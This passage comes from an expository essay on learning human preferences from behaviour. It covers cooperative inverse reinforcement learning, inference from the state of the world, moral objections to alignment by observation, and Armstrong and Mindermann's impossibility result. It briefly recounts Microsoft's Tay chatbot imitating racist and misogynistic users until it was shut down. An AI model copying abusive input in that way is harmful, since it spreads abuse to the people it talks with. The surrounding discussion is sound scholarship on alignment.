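where t counts the steps and E averages over the possible preferences, the starting states and everything left to chance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the machine can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ, so it does not need to remember everything the person has done.

The basic game has one person, who knows their own preferences, which stay the same throughout. The best pair of policies also depends on the two players being able to agree on how to play before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is infeasible in practice, although they think it might help train people to be better teachers.

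### Teaching, and reading actions as teaching

Although the definition doesn't require it, the person teaches and the machine learns because both share the reward, and the machine can earn more of it if it knows θ. A small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why a good teacher may not do what is best in the short run.

A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

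Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is making what she likes best infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is then 51, because she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

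Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while the mixed choice leads to a total value of 51 whatever θ is. She therefore does better making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If she ignored the robot, she would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that expects her to use the wider range can interpret her choice correctly, because it will take one of each to mean that she values the two about equally rather than exactly equally.

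Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in simulation, on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot acted alone from a random starting point. A person who tried only to collect as much reward as possible went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. A person who was teaching visited other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. It also learned best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the person's actions. It learned nothing if it assumed the actions were random, and if it assumed they were perfect, too many reward functions predicted the same path for it to tell them apart. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized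 Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same pattern in larger games, where the person taught and the robot interpreted the actions as teaching.

A robot that does not expect the person to teach it can leave them with no way to get what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with building blocks. Two blocks stand in a stack. The person adds one block, then the robot adds another. One possible target, the wide shape, needs both new blocks at the side. Another, the tall shape, needs one at the side and one on top.

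Suppose the person wants the wide shape and the robot gives it a prior probability of 20%. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot assumes she is building as if alone. Under that assumption, anyone who wanted the wide shape would make this move, while someone who wanted the tall shape would make it half the time, since they could place either block first. If the prior is b, the posterior is 2b / (1 + b), which here is 33%. The robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, the wide shape would already have been impossible. She therefore cannot get the wide shape whenever its prior is below a third. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that she is perfectly rational.

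The pragmatic robot, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it, assumes that the person is thinking about how a literal robot would respond. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because the literal robot would then be certain of her goal. A block at the side would leave it unsure and might lead it to place the wrong block, so only someone who wanted the wide shape would choose the side. When the pragmatic robot sees a block there, its belief in the wide shape approaches 100% as the person's assumed rationality increases, whatever prior above zero it started with.

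Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for optimal play if each goal has its own signalling actions and signalling does not reduce reward. The paperclip game meets neither condition, since the person loses 0.02 in reward by teaching when θ is 0.49, and her three possible actions cannot distinguish infinitely many values of θ. Even in the block game, the incentive to signal can be tiny. If the imagined literal robot is very reliable, it hardly ever places the wrong block by accident, so the person has to be extremely rational to notice the difference between her two moves.

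People may also not be teaching at all. If the robot's 20% prior is accurate and people build without thinking about the robot, those who want the tall shape will put their block at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape, so it fails in 40% of all cases. The literal robot does better here because it fails only the 20% who want the wide shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more readily to people's actions, and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is wrong. This is true in the block game. Anyone who learns how the pragmatic robot interprets a block can get the shape they want, whereas people who want the wide shape can never get it from the literal robot. This is a good argument for a household robot that someone uses every day, but a weaker one for a machine that each person uses only once, before they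 can learn how it interprets them.

### Evidence left in the state of the world

A machine can learn something about people before it has seen anyone act. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that by the time a robot arrives in a place, people have usually arranged it to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

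Suppose Alice has a 10% chance of breaking the vase each time she crosses the room if she doesn't care about it, and a 1% chance if she does. The probability that the vase survives 20 crossings is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, if she doesn't care, and 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, if she does. If the robot starts with even odds that she cares, finding the vase intact raises that probability to about 87%. If the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, it would survive either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

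The algorithm does the same with whole histories. For each candidate θ it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the state s₀ that the robot finds:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ).

It then looks for the θ that makes the observed state most probable, taking a prior into account. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a more informal explanation, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) write that the method draws strong conclusions from things that take effort. A basket of apples suggests that Alice wants them picked, because someone had to pick them. Dust settles on a vase whatever she wants, so a dusty vase is only weak evidence of her preferences.

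Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds against robots that avoid changing things. In one world, a toy train runs round a track. A robot penalised for any change from the starting state immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences left it running. In another world, the train needed a new battery, and two change-avoiding robots did not supply one unless the task explicitly rewarded keeping the train running. The inferring robot detected that a battery was gone and the train was still running, and put in the remaining battery.

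The machine's conclusion was partly wrong. It inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries around, because the evidence barely distinguished between the two. It still behaved correctly, as often happens when a machine stays in the environment where it learned. In a house with a drawer full of spare batteries, the mistaken inference that Alice disliked them might have led it to do something less helpful.

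The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot was given her starting point, correctly found no evidence that she cared about the vase, and walked through it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about her starting point, it considered pasts in which the vase had been in her way, and it avoided the vase. The added uncertainty helped only by luck. The original robot's mistake was to give the vase almost no value because it lacked evidence about it. A robot that remained unsure and could ask Alice would have had a reason to check first, like the machine with the pear tree.

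The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. In the example with made-up numbers, assuming 50 crossings instead of 20 raises the probability that she cares about the vase from 87% to 99%. With apples, a longer period has the opposite effect. Two apples in a basket after a few minutes suggest she is keen on harvesting, but two after a whole day suggest she isn't. Shah and colleagues found that assuming too long a period mostly preserved the robot's conclusions about what to avoid but worsened its conclusions about what to do.

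The robot in these experiments had a complete model of how its world worked and a hand-written list of the features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced skills in simulated robots from a single observed state.

People value some things they did not create. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. A robot that looked only for signs of human effort would not learn that people need it. The researchers considered this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

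If Alice has left clothes on the floor for weeks, the robot will infer that she puts little value on tidiness, which will conflict with her request to tidy up. In their experiments, Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the requested one, with a weight to balance them, though Shah and Krasheninnikov say that ideally the robot would ask. The robot can't tell from the clothes alone whether Alice doesn't mind the mess or hates it and has never had time to deal with it.

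## The objection that behaviour records harms people tolerate

In 1838, delegates to Pennsylvania's constitutional convention approved a ban on Black men voting by 77 votes to 45. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) cites the vote as a warning against settling moral questions by counting opinions. A machine that could infer exactly what the people around it wanted would have correctly learned that most delegates wanted the ban, but nothing it knew about them would have shown that the ban was wrong.

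In practice, people accept some harms to themselves or others, whether or not they would defend them. A machine that learns from people's behaviour learns from these tolerated harms too. In this form, the objection does not depend on noisy choices or missing data.

In their book chapter *Moral machines* (2020), the technology ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor argue that utility functions, goals and preferences suit computers well but have no ethical significance of their own. A utility function can rank cruelty above kindness as easily as the reverse. Observing people might reveal what a person or community prefers, they write, "but it will not indicate what is right, good, just, or appropriate". The philosopher John Symons quotes this passage with approval in his review of the book, *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and adds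 that raising "baby AI systems" cannot be left to researchers who only model existing preferences. Wallach knows the programme at first hand, since he and Stuart Russell chaired a series of workshops that brought leading AI developers together with philosophers, including Vallor.

### Machines with character

Wallach and Vallor hold that people can be sure of advanced machines only if the machines have something like virtue or moral character. The idea comes from virtue ethics, a tradition that includes Aristotle and Confucius. Virtue ethics is about what a person of good character would do, while other moral theories are mostly about which rules to follow or which action has the best consequences. In a 2022 Carnegie Council podcast with Wallach, Vallor explained that nobody is born with good character and that people acquire it through practice, along with practical wisdom, the ability to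 act well in situations that no rulebook covers.

Vallor also pointed out that a vicious person can be very good at making decisions under uncertainty and weighing trade-offs, but use those skills for selfish or harmful ends. The same concern applies to a machine that models people's preferences very well and aims only to satisfy them, because its conduct can only be as good as those preferences. A machine with good character might object to a custom that everyone around it accepted, as a few people objected to slavery when it was ordinary.

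Nobody has a convincing account of how to build a virtuous machine. Symons finds it unclear how a machine learning model could embody virtues. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (2026) goes further and argues that virtue requires acting for the right reasons, which takes a kind of experience machines lack, so a machine that behaved exactly as a virtuous person would still not be virtuous. That seems a serious problem for anyone who wants a machine to deserve moral praise, though a pedestrian might only need it to behave well.

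Another difficulty, according to *Virtues for AI* (2025), is that even designers who start from virtue ethics end up choosing a value themselves and making the machine maximise it. In one proposal, artificial agents aim to flourish, but the designer sets the parameters that determine what counts as flourishing, and the agents maximise the resulting number. The proposal therefore still follows Russell's standard model, though with a nobler objective. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* tries to avoid this problem by giving up goals. It proposes that AI systems should fit their actions to practices, which are networks of actions together with the criteria people use to judge and improve them. But practices can also include harms that people tolerate, so somebody would still have to judge the practices.

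The names of virtues also leave much unspecified. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Aligning to Virtues* asks whom a kind machine would be kind to, and what a dutiful machine would have a duty to.

The choice of teacher also matters. Vallor notes that Aristotle wanted to deny citizenship to skilled craftsmen because he thought it demeaning to provide services to others. Aristotle also defended slavery. A machine that learned good character from him would have learned these views too. Symons argues that deciding whether a machine may learn about sex from pornography, or about race from an extremist forum, is already a moral decision. He thinks such decisions need teachers who can criticise the norms of their own community.

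### From "is" to "ought"

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, who work at American business schools, turned the objection into an explicit argument. They complained that research on value alignment, the project of fitting AI to human values, had concentrated on the alignment and neglected the values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the complaint eight years later, finding that such research rarely tries to define values. The argument runs as follows:

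1. Premises that only describe the world cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do.
2. Alignment by observation uses only descriptions of what people do, choose and say.
3. So alignment by observation cannot by itself establish what a machine ought to do.

Philosophers often call a violation of the first premise the naturalistic fallacy, a name G. E. Moore introduced in 1903. For example, the fact that few people tell the truth does not imply that lying is ethical. The first premise needs careful wording, because a valid argument can join a moral claim to a factual one with "or". "Few people tell the truth" does imply that either some people lie or lying is ethical, because the first half of that conclusion is already true. Kim and colleagues deal with this by asking whether an argument's premises give any support to the moral half of its conclusion, and here they give none.

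The second premise depends on separating two meanings of "values". *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), by the same three authors, distinguishes what people find desirable, which an observer can study, from ethical principles, which an observer cannot infer from behaviour. Russell favours the word "preferences" for much the same reason.

Kim and colleagues' best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn conversation from the people who wrote to it. Some of them sent racist and misogynistic messages, Tay began replying in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. In a case that turned out well, Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned social norms from observing pedestrians, such as keeping to the right. Kim and colleagues attribute this result to the pedestrians' good behaviour. They suggest that the same method could have produced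 a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street, one that jostled its way through. The designers had in effect supplied the ethics themselves by choosing a place where people behaved well.

Kim and colleagues call this kind of learning "mimetic", meaning imitative. Their alternative is "anchored" alignment, which ties a machine's behaviour to values that need no further justification, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest except where moral philosophers usually allow lying, such as when an armed madman asks where your spouse is.

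They favour a "hybrid" in which the test comes from ethics and observation is used to check whether an action passes it. Under their generalisation principle, an action passes only if the reasons for it could still hold if everyone with those reasons did the same. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want one and can get away with it. The theft fails the test because, if everyone with those reasons stole, shops would lock up their watches and the thief would no longer get away with it. The claim about what shops would do is factual, so a machine could check it by asking shopkeepers.

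Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, call such claims "test propositions" and combine this principle with two others. One forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their consent. It permits pulling someone out of the path of a car they have not noticed, because that person planned to cross only if no car was coming. The other requires choosing, from the actions that satisfy the first two principles, one that can reasonably be expected to produce the most good overall.

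### Russell's moral premise

Russell's first principle is that machines ought to realise human preferences, so he does not need to derive an "ought" from an "is". Observation supplies only the factual premise, for example that Ana prefers coffee. It validly follows from the two premises that, other things being equal, the machine ought to bring her coffee.

Kim and colleagues anticipated this move and considered the premise that machines ought to have our values. In 2018 they conceded that it would fill the logical gap, but rejected it because most people cheat a little, so machines that imitated them would do harm, and because people do not even want the values they see in one another. In 2019 they called a similar premise "unacceptable on its face", since whole societies have practised and condoned slavery and racism. Trainers could keep bad conduct away from the machine, but its norms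 would then come from the trainers' own principles. In 2021 they answered that the original problem would "pop up again at a deeper level", because one could ask which facts justify the conclusion that machines ought to imitate us perfectly.

The answers from 2018 and 2019 work well against a principle that machines should imitate people, but Russell's principle does not call for imitation. The 2018 answer gives his principle a little support. If people dislike the cheating they see in others, that dislike is one of their preferences, and a machine that inferred it would have a reason not to cheat them.

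The 2021 answer also counts against its authors' own principles because, as they would insist themselves, no set of facts could justify those either. They derive these principles from the idea that a reason which justifies an action for one person justifies it for anyone in the same position, and they say they are not trying to convince readers that this kind of ethics is superior. Both sides therefore start from a moral premise that does not come from observation, so the gap between "is" and "ought" gives no grounds for choosing between them. The argument does show that "maximize the realization of human preferences", although it can look like an engineering specification, is a moral claim that needs a defence.

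The hybrid machine is also similar to Russell's, since both combine a moral premise with observation. Kim and colleagues even accept that if people generally prefer some state of affairs, this is rough evidence that it is good for them. The main difference is that in the hybrid, an action has to pass the tests of generalisation and autonomy before anyone compares benefits. Russell's first principle includes no such tests, so his machine would count the wishes of the Pennsylvania delegates along with those of the men they excluded.

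In *Morality first?*, Sharadin (2024) questions a different part of the critics' case. He argues that developers have no good reason to teach machines moral values before other kinds of value, and that doing so could distort the result if a particular philosophical view of value is correct. He seems right about the order of work, since a machine that must eventually recognise injustice can first learn how Ana takes her coffee.

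### Do the examples of copying count against inference?

Tay and the wheelchair learned by copying, so they are poor evidence against a machine that infers what people want from what they do. Such a machine learned from the bribe-taking official without copying him. Similarly, a wheelchair in New York that made these inferences might conclude that people who push through a crowd want to get to work on time and dislike being pushed themselves. It could then look for a quicker route.

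A better example, which Kim and colleagues present alongside the others, is the Moral Machine. This website from MIT's Media Lab shows visitors dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another, and it has collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. A separate group of researchers used Bayesian methods to infer from the responses how much utility people attached to saving a young person rather than an old one, or a woman rather than a man. Russell proposes the same general kind of inference from choices to preferences.

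If people in some country attached less value to members of a minority, the same method would detect that too, and designers who used the results would build the prejudice into their cars. The website avoids the problem by leaving race and ethnicity out of its dilemmas. Kim and colleagues reply that this omission is itself an ethical choice and makes the results an inaccurate description of the culture. A click on a website is weak evidence of what anyone would want on a real road, but better evidence might confirm the prejudice, and then there would be no decent motive behind it for the machine to serve instead. Inference can separate what people want from the harmful means they use to get it, but it can't prevent harm that is part of what they want or that they don't mind.

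### Custom, resignation and side effects

Whether a machine that serves preferences would perpetuate a tolerated harm depends a good deal on why people tolerate it.

Slavery was a customary harm to others. A machine that considered only slave owners' preferences would have supported it, but Russell's first principle refers to human preferences in general, and enslaved people had strong preferences against slavery, which they showed by escaping and rebelling. But the evidence was lopsided. Several American states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write, so the owners wrote most of the record, and someone who obeys under threat of a whipping can look willing to an observer who ignores the threat. A machine with a good model of threats could correct for much of this. It would then condemn slavery because the preferences against it were stronger than those in favour. The moral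 critics think slavery would have been wrong whichever preferences were stronger.

Adaptive preferences are wants that have shrunk to fit poor options. They are harder to deal with because the victim may show no sign of objecting. The political theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants adjust to what people can get. Amartya Sen cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta in which far fewer widows than widowers said they were in poor health, although widows there generally led harder lives. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for years. The men earned more and could win promotion, but she did not protest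 because she thought that was how things were.

A machine that watched Jayamma, or even asked her, might conclude that she was fairly satisfied. It could do so while correctly understanding how her present preferences produce her behaviour. Deprivation would have accidentally made her preferences easier to satisfy, which Russell fears a machine might do to people deliberately.

Russell has a partial reply. Preferences in his sense rank whole possible futures, including ones in which Jayamma has had equal pay and a chance of promotion. Her silence at the kiln is weak evidence of how she ranks those futures, because nobody ever offered them to her. A machine could learn more from what women like her do when they are offered equal pay or promotion. Elster suggested a way to tell whether a preference is only resignation. If someone comes to dislike city life by trying the country, the dislike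 should survive when a city flat becomes available again, whereas a dislike that was only resignation will tend to disappear.

But better options can also change what a person wants, so the machine would have to decide whether to trust the earlier or later preferences. It would also have to avoid treating every modest wish as resignation, since some people do want quiet lives. Nussbaum's solution is a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings, that a decent society owes everyone, whether or not they ask for them. This amounts to anchoring in Kim and colleagues' sense, and Russell's first principle has no equivalent.

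Some harms are side effects that people neither choose nor stop. For example, each of the 1,000 people in a town might choose between driving to work and staying at home. Driving is worth 5 to the driver, and the fumes from each car harm every resident by 0.01. Whatever the others do, each person gains 5 − 0.01 = 4.99 by driving, so everyone drives. The fumes then harm each person by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which leaves them at 5 − 10 = −5. They would all have been better off, at 0, if nobody had driven.

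A machine that treated each driver as having chosen the town's air would infer that they did not mind the smoke, but each driver chose only whether to add one car. Even if the machine modelled that choice correctly, it would learn almost nothing about the smoke from watching traffic. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, someone who hates the fumes this much drives 99.32% of the time, and someone who doesn't mind them at all drives 99.33% of the time. Complaints to the council or votes for a clean-air law would be far more informative.

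The moral critics' objection is weakest here, because the harm goes against the residents' own preferences. The machine only has to learn those preferences and help people act together, though a machine working for a single driver would still take her to work by car. Vallor describes something similar when she rejects the idea of democracy as a ledger of individual preferences. In the Carnegie Council podcast, she says that people can achieve a better world by cooperating than any of them could by having their own preferences indulged.

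### A dozen eggs

A shopper buys a dozen eggs from caged hens every week, although more expensive cage-free eggs are next to them on the shelf. She may know how the hens live and not care, care but not know, or know and care but be short of money. If a machine assigns these three explanations equal probability, and assigns the purchase a 90% chance under each, then observing the purchase leaves each explanation at one third. Observing a hundred more purchases wouldn't change that.

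Other evidence can tell them apart. Suppose the machine explains to the shopper how caged hens live, and the shop later sells both kinds of egg at the same price. The table gives invented but reasonable probabilities that she will buy caged eggs in a given week.

| Situation | She doesn't care | She didn't know | She is short of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prices, before the explanation | 90% | 90% | 90% |
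| Usual prices, after the explanation | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Equal prices, after the explanation | 50% | 5% | 5% |

If she still buys caged eggs at the usual prices after the explanation, the probability that she hadn't known falls from 33% to about 5%, and the probabilities of indifference and shortage of money rise to about 47% each. If she then buys caged eggs in a week when both kinds cost the same, the probability of indifference rises to 90%. If she buys cage-free eggs that week, shortage of money becomes the most likely explanation, at 61%. One cage-free purchase is weak evidence, because an indifferent shopper would pick cage-free eggs half the time at equal prices. If she buys cage-free eggs at equal prices four weeks in a row, the probability of shortage of money reaches 84% and that of indifference falls to about 6%.

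How a machine should help depends on why the shopper buys caged eggs. A shopper who didn't know would want the information, and one who is short of money would want help finding cheaper cage-free eggs or saving elsewhere in her budget. Buying more caged eggs would serve only the indifferent shopper. A machine that is still unsure therefore has a reason to investigate, as the gardening machine did when it asked about the pear tree.

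The machine could ask her, though she might give the answer that makes her look kinder. It could also look at how she votes. A shopper who can't afford to switch might still support a ban on cages, but she might also oppose one because it would raise the price of eggs. Or she may have avoided finding out about the cages. Kim and colleagues discuss "motivated blindness", an unconscious failure to notice unethical behaviour when noticing would be inconvenient. A shopper who always looks away from the picture on the carton does not fit neatly into any column of the table, so a machine that considered only those three explanations would have to choose one that fits her poorly.

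Suppose the evidence eventually shows that the shopper knows how the hens live, has plenty of money and does not care. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes aligning AI with revealed preferences from aligning it with ideal preferences, interests or values. A brief from the Munich institute IEAI (2026) describes ideal preferences as what people would want if they were rational and informed. Correcting for ignorance would not change this shopper's preferences, because she is already informed, and being rational does not require her to care about hens. A machine that has learned her preferences correctly can serve her faithfully while the hens remain in their cages. Under Russell's first principle, their suffering counts only as far as some human minds it, which leaves open whether animals should count in their own right.

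Under the critics' principles too, a designer who wants the machine to take account of caged hens has to decide that they count. Someone who buys caged eggs because they are cheap passes the generalisation test as long as the eggs would stay cheap if everyone did the same. The autonomy test protects plans based on reasons, which hens presumably don't have. Under the requirement to do the most good, the purchase would be wrong only if the hens were counted among those affected. A virtuous machine would object only if its kindness extended to hens.

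## The objection that observation cannot separate mistakes from preferences

A machine that had learned the egg shopper's preferences correctly would still leave the hens in their cages, and other critics doubt that a machine could learn preferences correctly just by watching people. People sometimes choose against their own preferences through ignorance, bias or weakness of will. A machine that confuses these mistakes with preferences will help people do things they regret or stop them doing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot distinguish mistakes from preferences using behaviour alone.

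### Four explanations of one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann, who did the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describe a person in two parts. A reward function R represents what the person wants. A planner p is the process, with all its biases, that turns R into behaviour. Together they produce the person's policy π:

p(R) = π.

The machine is given the person's complete policy, the best evidence that observation could provide. It can already predict everything the person will do, so watching for longer would add nothing. It then has to work backwards from the policy to p and R. This is like being given the number 12 and having to say which two numbers someone multiplied to get it. They could have been 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

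According to the first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof is that, for any policy π, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π.

Ana, who picks coffee over tea 88% of the time, shows what this means in practice. At least four explanations fit her habit.

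| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What a helpful machine brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | Coffee 1, tea 0 | Usually picks what she likes more (β = 2) | Coffee |
| Anti-rational | Coffee 0, tea 1 | Usually picks what she likes less (β = −2) | Tea |
| No preferences | Coffee 0, tea 0 | Picks coffee 88% of the time, whatever the rewards | Either |
| Fully rational | On each occasion, exactly the drink she picks | Always picks what she likes more | Whatever she would have picked |

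The anti-rational explanation uses a negative β in the formula for noisy rationality. If tea is worth 1 to Ana, coffee is worth 0, and β is −2, she picks coffee with probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)) = 1 / 1.135, or about 88%. The probability is the same if coffee is worth 1, tea is worth 0, and β is 2.

Armstrong and Mindermann's versions are more extreme. Their anti-rational agent always does what it wants least. Their agent with no preferences gives every outcome a reward of zero. Their fully rational agent wants to do exactly what it does, including apparent accidents such as stubbing a toe.

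Each drink Ana might order has the same probability under the noisily rational explanation as under the anti-rational one, so no number of orders can tell them apart. Observing her in a second café, which helped with hot and lukewarm coffee, doesn't help here because both explanations predict the same behaviour in every café. Asking her doesn't help either, because speech is also behaviour. If Ana tends to act against her wishes, she would tend to ask for coffee when she wants tea.

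The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on machines that cannot trust their information about rewards. Whatever such a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. If each drink could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Ana, bringing the wrong one could leave her worse off by 2. If the machine flips a coin to choose, its average loss is at most 1, and no other way of choosing can guarantee less.

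### Why simplicity does not settle it

Few people would take seriously the explanation that Ana loves tea. When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this rule would help separate mistakes from preferences. They measured the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A prior based on this measure halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in the program.

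They argue that any explanation of Ana's behaviour already contains her policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The strange explanations are barely longer than that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation of Ana can be. One adds only the instruction "ignore the reward and do this", and another adds "give a reward of 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else, then pick the highest".

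The true explanation probably needs more information, because it has to specify which of Ana's choices were mistakes and how serious each one was. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strange explanation adds 100 bits to the policy and the true one adds 200. The prior then favours the strange one by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰ to 1. Because both explanations predict the same behaviour, no evidence could reduce those odds.

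Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is longer, and they support this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include the size of every such bias. The conjecture seems plausible, but nobody can prove it without first defining a "reasonable" explanation, and a good definition would come close to solving the whole problem.

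Their result about reversed preferences does not depend on the conjecture. If we start with the true explanation, reverse everything the person wants, and have the planner aim for the lowest reward instead of the highest, the behaviour is the same and the program's length hardly changes. So even if the true explanation were one of the simplest available, simplicity would give the machine almost no reason to prefer it to the reversed one.

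The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation of Ana's behaviour is a single character long, but they would have to know that explanation first. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal account of the result, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models. He still thinks it suggests that those methods would fail too. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the result.

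### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People do work out what other people want, often from a glance. Since their theorem applies to human observers as well, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they did not get from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For example, assuming that β is positive, so that people pick what they want more often than what they don't, is enough to rule out the tea-loving Ana.

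A commenter on Armstrong's post thought a few such assumptions would be enough. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seemed to rule out several strange reward functions. Armstrong replied that ruling out any one reward function is easy, but that a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Adding examples until only the right reward function was left would amount to writing that function by hand.

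Another suggestion in the same discussion was to assume that people are good at getting what they want. Its proposer noticed that this tends to mistake means for ends. A man who works long hours to pay for his daughter's treatment is very good at earning money, and a machine might conclude that money is his goal. On a larger scale, if people are making the future worse without realising it, a machine that assumed they were competent would infer that they wanted it worse.

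Every working method of inverse reinforcement learning already includes normative assumptions, so the need for them does not refute Stuart Russell's programme. It does qualify his third principle, that the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour, because the designer has to supply the assumption that makes behaviour informative. Hardly anyone would object to assuming a positive β, but people disagree more about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people gave different answers about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In another study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Russell's approach avoids installing one group's values, but it still requires somebody's view of what a mistake is, so a machine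 that adopts its designers' assumptions may treat another culture's preferences as errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as a case of the gap between "is" and "ought". Kim and colleagues used the same gap to argue that what a machine ought to do cannot be derived from facts about what people want. In the theorem, the gap appears earlier, before the machine knows what people want. The comparison is slightly strained, because whether Ana likes tea seems to be a fact about her. If so, the evidence might be in her head rather than in her behavior.

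Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether reading an agent's reasoning would reveal its preferences. In their example, a poker player with a very strong hand calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with her opponent, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The reasoning differs in the two cases, so someone who could read it could tell which outcome she wants. But they would need to know what each part of the reasoning stood for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. Armstrong's post describes a case where even that might not be enough. An imaginary agent presses one button until an outsider uses a switch, and then presses another. The switch could be brain surgery forced on the agent, a release from tiresome social obligations, or a change in what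 gives it pleasure. The post gives the agent's complete program, and all three interpretations fit it.

### Inferring values from other values

A machine could also infer some of a person's preferences from their other preferences. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the problem that people care about far more than they ever have occasion to show. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He inferred this from other things the cousin probably values, such as good health, and not from how the cousin has acted around scorpions.

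He proposes that machines should represent why people value things as well as how much. In his formula, the value of an outcome is what it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose Miriam values catching flu at −10 and avoiding it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.05 × (−10) − 0.20 × (−10) = 1.5 to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. A machine that knew only that she had chosen the vaccine might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated, and would not learn that she wants to avoid flu.

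This is a good answer to the problem of situations nobody has faced before. It is also somewhat reassuring about catastrophes, because a machine could infer that people don't want one without seeing them live through one. But it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann. If Miriam valued flu at +10, the same formula would give the vaccine a value of −1.5, and an anti-rational Miriam would still get vaccinated, because reversing every value leaves the connections between them intact. The machine therefore needs at least one reliable value before it can infer the rest, and an error in that one will spread to the others.

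The method also has to assume that people's values fit together rationally and that the machine has accurate information about their beliefs. Someone may value smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine that inferred both the value and the false belief should fetch that person cigarettes.

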